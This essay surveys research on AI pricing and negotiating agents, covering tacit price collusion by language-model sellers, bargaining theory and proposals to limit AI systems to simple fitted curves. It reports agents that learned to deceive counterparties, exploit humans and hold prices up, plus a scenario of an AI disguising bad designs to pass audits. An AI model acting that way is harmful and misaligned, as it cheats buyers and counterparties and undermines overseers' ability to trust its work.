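The summary agent earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit against each of four standard programs over 2,000 periods. It did this by undercutting its rival, charging less 57 to 60 percent of the time in the last 200 periods. The standard programs were still trying high prices and would have needed many thousands more periods to stop. Buyers kept 72 to 84 percent of the surplus in these markets and paid more than when two summary agents competed.

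The raw-history agent earned 63 percent of the combined profit in a single run against Exp3, another bandit algorithm. It also played against a simple rule that raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step after a period without sales. From the third period on, the agent charged the same price as the rule. The two split the market each time, so the rule made a sale every period and kept raising its price. Both reached 0.36 in period 21 and stayed there, each earning 130 a period, ten times what they would earn at the top of the competitive range.

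The advantage shrank or disappeared against full-information learners. One of them, coin betting, priced one or two steps below the raw-history agent's high prices and took 71 percent of the combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Against a learner that best-responds to a weighted average of its rival's past prices, the agent earned 46 percent of the combined profit over a 100-period run, but only about 35 percent in the last 40 periods.

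A seller can earn more from a small share at a high price than from an equal share at a low one. The two sellers together earn 90 a period at a price of 0.19, and 29 percent of that is 26, twice what each would earn if both charged 0.126. The language model could therefore earn less than its rival and still gain from the high price, at the buyers' expense.

### One seller holds the price up and another undercuts it

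Bichler and colleagues describe a related pattern they call anchor-and-harvest, in which one seller keeps returning to a high price while another charges slightly less and takes the customers. The researchers observed it when a raw-history agent competed with a summary agent that updated its prices every period.

When the two agents could see each other's prices, their prices reached the top of the range after about 45 periods. In the last 100 periods, the raw-history agent always charged 0.36. The summary agent charged the same two-thirds of the time and one step less the rest of the time, and earned 66 percent of the combined profit. The raw-history agent never matched the lower price, but still earned about 87 a period, more than six times what it would have earned if both sellers had charged 0.126.

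When the summary agent could not see its rival's prices, the average price was lower, at 0.26, but still far above the competitive range. The summary agent learned from its own sales that high prices could be profitable. It earned 71 percent of the profit in the last 100 periods, even though its rival had more information and could set prices more finely. Hiding rival prices therefore does not guarantee competition if another seller keeps its price high.

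These results come from one run each, and other runs ended differently. Four raw-history agents held the price at 0.36 from period 74 on. In another run, three raw-history agents repeatedly undercut one another and then raised prices again. With one raw-history agent and two summary agents, prices fell close to the competitive level. Two sellers using the language model GPT-5.6 Terra split the profit equally when the model's extra reasoning was off. When it was on, the price stayed high, but the seller with the raw history took 96 percent of the profit.

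### Sellers that differ in patience and information

Most firms will probably not use identical pricing agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, started with a simple model of when a threat can support a high price. Let C be a seller's profit when both charge the high price, N its profit when both charge the Nash price, and D its profit in a period when it alone drops to the Nash price. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ and then charges the Nash price forever, the seller does best to keep its price high only if a dollar next period is worth at least this much to it today:

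(D − C) / [D − C + ρ(C − N)].

In the two-mill example, with prices in units of $60, C is 0.500 at the monopoly price, N is 0.444 and D is 0.556. To sustain that price, a seller must value next period's dollar at 50 cents or more if its rival notices every price cut, and at 67 cents or more if the rival notices only half of them. Both sellers have to meet this condition, so one impatient or badly informed seller should be enough to end the high price.

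Keppo and colleagues tested this with versions of the language model DeepSeek-R1. They told patient sellers to value next period's profit at 95 percent of this period's, and myopic sellers to ignore future profit. They averaged each result over ten runs of up to 1,000 periods.

| Sellers in the market | Average price | Above two-seller Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two myopic | 1.47 | about 0% |
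| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience and information lowered prices, as the model predicts, but not all the way to the Nash price. In one typical run, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the myopic one 1.60. The best one-period response to 1.65 is about 1.55, so the myopic seller roughly followed its instructions. The patient seller kept both prices up by not cutting its own price to match. By the demand formula, the patient seller earned about 0.26 a period and the myopic one 0.30, compared with 0.22 each at the Nash price.

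Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. The table overstates this effect because it compares every market with the two-seller Nash price, even though the Nash price falls as sellers are added. Lee gives a Nash price of 1.33 for four sellers with the same demand settings, and four patient sellers charged about 23 percent more than that. With five sellers, the Nash price is about 1.31, and the sellers charged about 15 percent more. But prices with five sellers did not settle within 1,000 periods, so a larger market may still make high prices less stable.

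### Markets that mix models from different companies

Lee put four sellers in each market and used inexpensive models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. The models used as little extra reasoning as their settings allowed. Each of the 11 combinations had 20 runs of 200 periods. Lee measured profits on a scale from 0 percent at the Nash level to 100 percent at the monopoly level.

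When all four sellers used the same model, the figure was 79 percent for Claude, 72 percent for Gemini and 24 percent for DeepSeek. It was negative for GPT because its sellers' prices drifted to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and drove many buyers away. A regulator that looked only at profits could mistake this for competition.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers reached 92 percent, while a market with one seller of each kind reached only 2 percent. Lee attributes much of the difference to Gemini, which raises profits in the markets it joins. But no difference between a mixed market and its single-model counterparts remains statistically significant after a correction for testing seven mixtures.

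The sellers that kept prices up did not earn the most. In markets with two models, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT sellers. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both lowered their prices quickly during the first 30 periods and rarely changed them afterward. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini cut its price in the next period 22 percent of the time and Claude 18 percent, so DeepSeek could charge a little less and take more of the customers.

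This looks more like price leadership than a system of threats. In price leadership, one firm sets a price and others charge slightly less. The behavior also raises doubts about how well the models understood their rivals. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at the opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the Nash profit. In their notes, the models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave, although any of them could have earned far more by cutting its price.

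### High prices without threats

A seller can also raise prices by exploiting the way its rival learns, without threatening it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers of identical goods that cost nothing to make, and a buyer who will pay up to 1. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, like the seller of advertising space in the earlier example. Ordinary competition would push the price almost to zero.

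Suppose the other seller picks its price at random each period, with every price from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the learner charges p, it sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. It therefore settles at the most profitable price, 0.5, and earns an average of 0.25. The random seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and so earns an average of 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, although neither seller has threatened the other and the random seller has ignored its rival.

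The second seller can do better by choosing its random prices more carefully. Suppose the chance that its price is above p is 0.37/p for every p from 0.37 up to 1, which means that in 37 percent of periods it charges exactly 1. The learner then earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37 at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment to the probabilities makes a price just below 1 its best choice. At that price, the learner sells only when the second seller charges 1. The second seller sells in the other 63 percent of periods, at an average price of about 0.58. Each earns about 0.37 per period, and the buyer pays 0.74 on average.

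Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found average prices close to this in calculations with up to 200 possible prices. They also proved a smaller but positive minimum that applies to any no-regret learner. It holds whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices completely at random, so that seller could find a suitable strategy by trying several and keeping the most profitable, without modeling its rival's reasoning. Both sellers gain at the buyer's expense, whereas the seller of advertising space lost money to the advertiser that exploited its program.

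High prices can last even when neither seller could gain much by switching to a different program. This requires a learner that meets a stricter standard called no swap regret, which means that it could not have gained by replacing one price with another every time it used the first.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) replies that a regulator could still catch the second seller by applying a standard of this kind to both, because prices cannot stay high if both sellers meet it. In the example, the records would show the learner charging just under 1 in every period, so the second seller could apparently have earned almost 1 a period, instead of 0.37, by always charging slightly less. The second seller could object that the learner would soon have lowered its price too, but the audit would still identify the second seller as the one whose prices kept the market from becoming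 competitive.

### How much the reasoning adds

Most of a language model's measured advantage over standard programs seems to come from adapting faster. The summary agent earned more than 70 percent of the profit without seeing its rivals' prices. Bichler and colleagues also built a simple rule to imitate it. The rule mostly repeats its recent prices, favours those that have been profitable, and rarely tries higher ones. It contains no model of the rival, but when it replaced the language model in the same markets, its average price at the end differed by only 0.020, or about one and a half price steps.

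Information about rivals seems to matter much more when language models compete with each other. Two raw-history agents earned about 110 each per period, and two summary agents about 6.5 each. The difference is an upper limit on what reasoning about rivals adds, because the agents differed in several other ways and seeing a rival's price is useful even without a theory of its behaviour. A seller that only matched the prices of the rule that raises its price after every sale would also have reached the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues' changes to the notes are better evidence that reasoning itself raises prices, but the measured effect was small.

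None of these experiments compared a language model with a program that fits a curve to its rival's past reactions and plans several periods ahead. Coin betting comes closest, because it used the rival's posted prices without forming hypotheses about the rival. It earned more than twice as much as the language model, but only because the language model kept its price high for so long.

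## Bargaining between two parties

A seller with thousands of customers can test its prices on them, and a generator in Texas could look up its rivals' bids from three days earlier. The steel planner has no such data if it can buy from only one mill and the mill has no other customer. The mill would accept anything above $500 a tonne and the planner would pay up to $900, but they may negotiate only once a decade. Even a record of past contracts would help little, because each price depended on how badly each side needed a deal that year and what it believed about the other.

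Both sides would gain from any price between $500 and $900, but economists have found conditions under which rational bargainers would settle on a single price.

### How patience sets the price

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. A player who refuses a proposal makes the next one a round later. Both players value money less the later they receive it, with discount factors of d1 and d2 per round.

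Let x be the share that player 1 gets when it proposes, and y the share that player 2 gets when it proposes. By refusing an offer, player 2 can get y a round later, which is worth d2 × y now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly that much, so 1 − x = d2 × y. When player 2 proposes, the same reasoning gives 1 − y = d1 × x. Combining the two equations gives

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2).

*Information Bargaining* (2025) restates the theorem and explains that this is the only outcome in which neither player relies on a threat it would not carry out. The players agree in the first round, and a player gets more if it is more patient.

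Suppose the planner makes the first offer and has a discount factor of 0.9. If the mill has loans to repay and a discount factor of 0.8, the planner gets 71 percent of the $400 gap and pays $614 a tonne. If the mill has the same costs but a discount factor of 0.9, the planner gets 53 percent and pays $689.

A planner that wrongly thinks the mill is impatient will offer $614, and the mill will refuse. If the planner then corrects its mistake, they settle a round later at $711. Allowing for the delay, the mistake costs the planner $40 a tonne, or $200 million on five million tonnes.

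The planner also needs to know what the mill believes about the planner's patience. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9, but the mill thinks the planner's is 0.8. The mill then expects to do well by waiting and refuses anything below $757, so it would reject the planner's offer of $689 even if the planner had estimated the mill's patience perfectly.

Small differences can matter even more when delay has a fixed cost per round. Rubinstein proved that the first proposer then gets everything if its cost is lower than the other player's. If each round costs the planner $1.00 a tonne and the mill $1.01, the planner pays $500.

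Real people don't bargain quite as Rubinstein's model predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rationality, affected the outcome. Players seemed to adjust their opening proposals based on their last agreement, and they tended to refuse lopsided offers. Someone who bargains with many such people might predict them better from their past behaviour than from Rubinstein's formula.

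### Fitting an acceptance curve

A company that buys used cars online may make thousands of offers a month to owners it will never deal with again. Suppose it can resell a certain model for $10,000. Its records show that the share of owners who accept an offer rises in a straight line from zero at $2,000 to 80 percent at $10,000. If the company makes each owner one take-it-or-leave-it offer of p dollars, its average profit per owner is

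(10,000 − p) × (p − 2,000) / 10,000.

The best offer is $6,000. Forty percent of owners accept it and the company earns $4,000 on each car, or $1,600 per owner contacted. It would earn $1,500 per owner by offering either $5,000 or $7,000. This is the same calculation that a dominant buyer makes when facing many suppliers, with the acceptance rate in place of the quantity supplied.

Bargainers who make counteroffers can be predictable too. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined offers in seven settings, including used-car sales, injury claims, rickshaw rides and trade tariffs. In all seven, people favoured offers halfway between the two most recent offers.

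A fitted curve could easily capture the habit of splitting the difference, but anyone who relied on the curve would be tempted to exploit the habit. If a buyer has offered $60 and usually proposes the midpoint, a seller who asks for $140 instead of $100 can expect the next offer to be $100 instead of $80. Buyers who noticed this would probably stop proposing the midpoint.

### What eBay's offers reveal

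The largest body of field data comes from eBay's Best Offer listings, where a seller posts a price and buyers can propose a lower one. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 25 million of these listings. One-third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as Rubinstein's model predicts when both sides know everything relevant. Most of the others involved delay or ended in disagreement, which economists usually explain by each side's uncertainty about the other. More patient buyers paid less, and experienced bargainers did better. A curve that gives the acceptance rate for a single offer leaves out much of this back-and-forth.

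Green and Plunkett (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, put the same data to a more ambitious use. They wanted to train a program to bargain by trial and error, but it needed millions of practice negotiations, which they couldn't run on eBay. They therefore fitted a neural network to the records. Given a listing and the offers so far, the network predicts when buyers will arrive, what they will offer and how sellers will respond. The program then practised against these simulated buyers and sellers.

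As a seller, the program learned to refuse most first offers, especially generous ones. A buyer who asks for only a small discount is probably willing to pay more, and often pays the full price once a refusal makes it look firm. As a buyer, it made lower opening offers than people do and bargained for longer, according to Green and Plunkett's earlier paper, *The Science of the Deal* (2022). They estimate that in both roles it closed more deals than people do, and at better prices.

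The network is only a reduced-form model, but Green and Plunkett write that they trained the program to "exploit humans". Refusing a good offer works by changing what the buyer believes about the seller. Human sellers also use this mild tactic, but a fitted model detailed enough to teach it to a program does not provide mind-model safety.

The data recorded whether an offer came with a message but not the message's text, so the network couldn't distinguish a friendly offer from a rude one. Nobody in the data had offered $0, so the network couldn't learn that sellers refuse such offers. Green and Plunkett therefore limited the program to common offers. This limit works on eBay, where each side can make at most three offers, but a longer negotiation could soon reach situations that the data didn't cover.

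### When the other side learns the rule

Green and Plunkett's selling tactic might stop working if many sellers adopted it, because buyers would learn not to open with generous offers. The car company could run into a similar problem if it started raising its offers. Suppose it offers $6,000, then $8,000 to everyone who refuses. At first, owners don't expect the second offer. Forty percent accept the first and another 20 percent accept the second, so the company earns $2,000 per owner instead of $1,600.

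Once owners know the rule, those who don't mind waiting a few days will hold out for the second offer, like buyers who expect Coase's monopolist to cut its price. If they all do, 60 percent accept $8,000, and the company earns only $1,200. A reputation for never raising an offer would prevent this, but the acceptance curve doesn't show how many refusals it would take to build one.

Competition can also undermine a rule learned in isolation. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a freight market where shippers and carriers negotiate in pairs, but an agreed deal can fall through if one side has a better one elsewhere. One carrier program, trained only in isolated negotiations, did better than all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them, it found a match only 16 percent of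 the time, down from 62 percent.

### Tournaments between language models

Language models can negotiate with an unfamiliar counterpart and try to infer its position from what it writes. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models released in 2025. The rules resembled eBay's, with up to ten rounds. Each model was given its own price limit but not the other's, and in a third of the cases no price could benefit both. The table shows the average share of the available gains that each model captured in the remaining cases, counting failed negotiations as zero.

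| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 55% |

As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times the lowest price it could accept, while the other sellers opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any other seller and closed 96 percent of its deals. It ended up charging more to buyers who gave in easily. In completed deals, it captured 88 percent of the gains against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68 percent against another copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, revealing how much it was willing to pay. It also closed the fewest deals.

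When no price could benefit both sides, o3 as the buyer got sellers to accept a loss in 5 percent of cases. GPT-4.1 sellers accepted one in 11.5 percent of cases, and o3 sellers never did. All the models had received the same negotiating advice, which included opening aggressively, so o3 didn't have to come up with that tactic itself. Its pressure worked mainly on weaker models, which is a concern if companies use strong models to bargain with consumers who have weak ones.

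Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The models agreed 98.9 percent of the time but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. When delay was costly, the extra rounds wasted 21 to 34 percent of the possible gains. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

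Patience mattered most for how the models divided the gains, as Rubinstein's formula would suggest. The discount factors in the models' instructions, which both sides knew, accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in the split. Liang and Xu found that a firm can therefore raise its payoff by giving its agent a well-chosen discount factor different from its own, though the best choice depends on the model and on whether the firm is buying or selling.

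The buyer's share of the gains also depended on which company made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. If thousands of firms use the same few models, even a one-off negotiation could become predictable, because a firm can study how other copies of the model it faces behave. An acceptance curve might then work where a one-off negotiation with a human would provide no data to fit it to.

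Simpler programs can still beat language models at bargaining. In the freight market, nine language models lost to the two strongest specialized programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One program calculated the offer with the best expected result, and the other had learned to imitate a stronger negotiator. But the language models were small enough to run on a single workstation and far weaker than the leading models of 2026. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also describe MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent. It beat the strongest entries from four editions of an annual competition for negotiating programs, apparently because the competition's problems were too regular for opponent modelling to help.

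### Deals for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees for a week without consulting them. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions, some people were represented by Claude Opus 4.5 and others by the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another version.

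People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated their deals as fair as people represented by Opus rated theirs, and of the 28 people who were represented once by each model, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. The participants were colleagues trading small items, so a market with more at stake might be less friendly.

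In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found that models differed widely in how well they bargained for consumers, and that they made costly errors such as overspending. A person would have trouble detecting either problem if their agent never reported the better deal it could have made.

### Rewards for understanding and for misleading

If both the planner and the mill have a discount factor of 0.9, knowing this saves the planner from a mistake that would cost $40 a tonne. The planner would gain even more by making the mill believe that the planner's discount factor is 0.95. The mill would then accept $624 a tonne instead of $689, saving the planner $65 a tonne, or about $327 million on five million tonnes. Training a program only to pay less would therefore reward it for misleading the mill as well as for understanding it.

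Well before modern language models, negotiating programs learned to mislead. Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained programs on 5,808 conversations in which people divided up items that they valued differently. The programs then practised against each other and planned what to say by simulating the rest of the conversation. Although the researchers had not designed them to, some feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a "compromise".

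*EvoEmo* (2025) describes seller agents that evolved to get the highest price. They used psychological pressure and white lies, such as falsely claiming that another buyer was interested. Honest cooperation could also earn a good price, but the paper argues that mild deception was easier for the selection process to find. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that untrained agents often give in early or reveal their price limits. Its buyer agent, trained to pay less while staying within budget, first learned to open with a low anchor price and then went through three more stages of strategy.

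How much agents gain from the lying itself is less clear. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models bargain over groceries and household goods, sometimes with only one side knowing the other's limit. Another model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. The informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3. One seller could have accepted its cost of $1.29 but offered $1.95, 51 percent more, as a "fair price".

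The informed side usually got less than half of the gains. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer that didn't know the seller's limit got 70 percent, compared with 52 percent when both sides knew everything. The uninformed agents made ambitious offers, and the informed agents conceded towards those offers.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model only to increase its own profit. Training it as a buyer lowered the price by 45 percent of the available gains and its honesty score by 0.35 points. Training it as a seller lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72 points, and in one version the average buyer paid more than its limit. When they trained one model to play both sides, it closed fewer deals and wasted up to 14 percent of the gains. The trained agents' messages often stayed bland while their offers became more extreme, so tougher offers probably explain more of the extra profit than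 better lies.

Understanding the other side can also help both parties. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Friendly agents closed more deals, while dominant ones got more from each deal they closed. The overall winner prepared by assessing its counterpart's priorities as well as its own. It ranked near the top for the total value it created, the share it claimed and how satisfied its counterparts were.

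The agent that claimed the most value instead tricked its counterparts into revealing their positions. It ranked in the bottom 4 percent for counterpart satisfaction, which kept it from winning overall. The competition's scoring rewarded satisfaction and joint gains, and some negotiations covered several issues, so the two sides could trade concessions. When the parties bargain over price alone, every dollar one side gains comes from the other, and a program that understands its counterpart can offer that counterpart little beyond a quicker agreement.

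A company that uses only acceptance curves can still learn to mislead. Suppose the car company tests a message saying that its offer expires tonight, and acceptance at $6,000 rises from 40 to 45 percent, increasing profit per owner from $1,600 to $1,800. A program that picks messages by their acceptance rates will keep this one, whether or not the offer expires.

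## Whether an AI system can be held to fitted curves

A rule against modelling minds would not stop the car company's program from learning to mislead owners. The rule was proposed with other dangers in mind too, and for systems far more capable than one that buys cars.

### A short list of permitted mind models

The behaviorist genie in Arbital is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user and can model minds only with an approved list of simple models. This rule should prevent manipulation and the simulation of sentient people, make it harder for the AI to improve itself, and keep it from modelling distant superintelligences. The AI could still understand materials and machines extremely well, which might be enough for very valuable work.

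Arbital describes two ways to build such a system. In the first, a general AI detects when a problem is about to require a model of a mind and switches to a permitted model. Its designers would need a class of models that were certainly not sentient, and a reliable way to tell when the AI was modelling a person or something that people had partly affected. In the second, engineers build the AI entirely from algorithms they understand, give it little ability to model people, and have to stop it from building models of people elsewhere. People could approve each new subject before the AI models it, but they could not keep up if it requested a new one every second.

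*Thoughts on Human Models* adds an argument about audits. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and officials review the design. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about officials, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of what they approve, it may have found a bad design that looks good. For example, if half its designs are good and officials approve 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones, an approved design has an 82 percent chance of being good. If the AI learns to disguise bad designs so that officials approve 80 percent of them, the chance falls to 53 percent.

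Knowledge of people could also make a programming error worse. A bug that reverses an AI's goal is likely to have less horrible results if the goal was to solve puzzles than if it was to satisfy human desires. Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their arguments decisive, but they wanted more work on systems without human models, alongside work on systems that have them.

Neither source discusses prices, so applying the proposal to markets is an extrapolation. But a fitted supply or demand curve seems an obvious candidate for the approved list, because it summarises what thousands of people do in a few numbers without describing how any of them think. It also suits the second design, since an engineer can read every number in it.

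### What networks learn about other agents

A neural network that predicts how a market will respond may have millions of adjustable numbers, and its designers don't choose what each one represents. The network could learn to represent the people whose decisions set the prices because doing so improves its predictions.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained small networks to play a video game in which two cooks make soup together. Partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the network controlled which job its partner did. The training rewarded only progress with the soup. Simple statistical models called linear probes predicted the partners' speeds from the networks' internal activity much better than chance.

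They did this much less well when the network could not choose its partner's job. In another version, the network couldn't see its partner and could only infer the partner's competence from its own progress. It still delivered 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a network trained with a single partner and 1.1 for one without memory.

These results should concern anyone who trains a network to trade on a large scale. A price-maker influences its counterparties by definition, and a large one deals with many different kinds. If it can also remember them, it meets all the conditions that encouraged the cooks to model their partners. But the experiment covered only one cooperative game, and the probes tested only for each partner's speed at two jobs. A model with two numbers per partner is hardly more detailed than an elasticity, so it might belong on the approved list.

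Language models can represent beliefs as well as abilities. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave models short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They found that Llama-3-70B links each character to a container and a drink by their order in the story, and looks up the link when asked what a character believes. To test this, they copied some of the model's internal activity from a second story into the first. The correct answer was coffee in the first story and tea in the second, but the model answered beer, which was the drink in the first story at the position the copied activity pointed to. If the activity had contained the answer itself, the model would have said tea.

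*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for similar representations in models playing games. Probes read an opponent's strategy or hidden card more accurately than the models could state it when asked. The models used this information poorly. In about 95 percent of the repeated games, they would have earned more by best-responding to the strategy the probe read from their own activity. When the researchers altered this activity to represent a different strategy, the models' play shifted in the expected direction in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance.

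An inspector therefore can't rely on a model's own account of what it has inferred about a counterparty. Good results are not a reliable sign of what it has inferred either, as Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) found in *Beyond Successful Play* with a repeated game of hide-and-seek. Training a small model on good moves raised its average score as the seeker from −13.5 to 2.3 against one opponent. Yet a similarly trained version's reports of what its opponents believed were less accurate than a constant answer of 50 percent. The larger GPT-5.4 was evidently better at using a belief than at working one out. It chose the best move in 67 percent of decisions on its own and in 96 percent when the researchers told it what the opponent believed.

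*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models' representations of other people's beliefs affect what the models do, but also that these representations change when someone rewords the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter. The models tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may track beliefs more reliably.

### Keeping a response model simple

Designers can limit what a response model receives, what form it takes and how many people it averages over.

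Memory of individuals may be the most important input to restrict. *Readable Minds* (2026) reports that language models playing long sessions of poker built sophisticated models of their opponents only if they had persistent memory, and built none in any run without it. A steel-buying program could receive dates, quantities and prices but no names, messages or records of how each mill had bargained.

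Holding an AI system to fitted curves need not hurt its performance much. *Detecting Toxic Flow* (2023) considers a currency broker who loses money when a client's trade soon becomes profitable for the client. The paper argues that predicting the outcome of each trade from market conditions is more effective than trying to work out which clients are well informed, because an uninformed client sometimes makes a lucky trade that costs the broker just as much.

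The form of the model matters because a flexible one can recover some of the information the designer left out. A large network could identify a mill that always sells in lots of 7,300 tonnes without seeing its name, but a curve with two or three parameters could not. The designer would still have to check the curve for mistakes that make pumping the price look profitable.

Averaging works only if the market has enough people in it. On the planner's curve, each extra dollar per tonne brings in another 50,000 tonnes of steel. If 30,000 of those come from one mill, the curve mostly describes that mill's managers, even though it has only two numbers. A designer could require that no single supplier account for more than a tenth of the response, and switch the program off when one does.

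Regulators have already written limits of this kind. The US Justice Department (2025) proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under the proposal, three existing models could not be trained with a geographic variable narrower than a state, and future models trained on landlords' confidential data could not use one narrower than the country. According to *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, confidential training data would also have to be at least 12 months old and unconnected to any active lease. When recommending a rent, the software could use only the landlord's own data and public information. RealPage would admit no wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval when Newsday reported on it.

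The Justice Department's limits, which were meant to stop landlords from coordinating, show that a legal order can specify how old and how local a model's data may be. They do not address psychological modelling. A similar order aimed at the risks of modelling other agents' minds would not stop sellers from driving prices up together, since they can do so even when each fits a curve to its own sales.

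A general ban on modelling people would be harder to enforce. Steel prices, ore shipments and furnace repairs all depend on human decisions, so a strict version of Arbital's test would forbid even the demand curve, while a loose version might permit the eBay network from which a program learned to exploit people. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers.

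Probes would help less than the experiments suggest. Mon-Williams's team knew how fast each partner was, and Sobotka's team knew each opponent's strategy, so they could train probes to detect these facts. Nobody has a record of how desperate each mill's sales director was on each date. A probe can also miss information that a model has. In a word-guessing game, Sobotka and colleagues could not use their usual kind of probe, and the substitute identified the secret word less accurately than the models did when asked.

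Checking that a program contains only a two-number curve is much easier, but the check has to cover everything that influences the orders. If a language model times the planner's purchases based on the trade press, the system can track people's beliefs even if its price curve is simple.

### What human supervisors would lose

Avoiding models of people may also weaken human oversight. Supervisors could reward the planner only for a low steel bill, which would teach it little about them. But a bad method can also produce a low bill, so many safety proposals have people assess a system's reasoning as well as its results. Each assessment gives the system information about what people find convincing. If supervisors withhold these assessments to keep the system ignorant of people, it may develop ways of reasoning that they can't follow.

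Defenders of the restriction reply that manipulation and incomprehensible reasoning are different risks, and that researchers should work on both. They also think the restriction could make a system easier to inspect. An inspector can probably tell thoughts about furnaces from thoughts about people. It would be much harder to tell whether the system is using its model of a person honestly or to manipulate that person, because the model may look nearly the same in both cases. If the system isn't supposed to model people at all, the inspector only has to check whether it does.

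How much this matters depends on the task. A system that solves engineering problems could learn little about people except through its supervisors' comments, so those comments might greatly increase what it knows about them. A system that sells insurance has to learn about people anyway, so the comments would add little. The steel planner is somewhere in between, but the objection is much weaker if the planner uses only a curve. Its supervisors can read the curve, recalculate the best order and reject it without sending the program a comment to learn from. The objection seems strong for a general AI whose reasoning nobody can recalculate.

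### The pull towards richer models

A commenter on the Arbital entry raised the most obvious doubt about durability, that nobody would accept "such a massive efficacy hit" for safety. The commenter thought people would accept it only if every other reasonable approach had failed and either the world were extremely well coordinated or a single well-coordinated group controlled it.

Holding a system to fitted curves may reduce profit only slightly. In Texas, a generator with perfect knowledge of its rivals' bids would have earned only about 1 percent more than one that reused three-day-old bids, so its owner would have no strong reason to replace the curve. The temptation is greater when a company deals with people one at a time and has a long record of each.

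Banks are in this position. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that the financial company Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users, including payments, trades and taps in its app. The network can process thousands of events from one person's history. The table compares three sizes of the network with Revolut's existing specialised models.

| Task and measure | 10 million parameters | 100 million | 1 billion |
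|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan defaults (PR-AUC) | +70% | +98% | +130% |
| Recommending products (mAP) | +11% | +32% | +41% |
| Spotting recurring payments (F1) | +5% | +6% | +6% |
| Predicting whether a user will be profitable (PR-AUC) | −1% | 0% | +2% |

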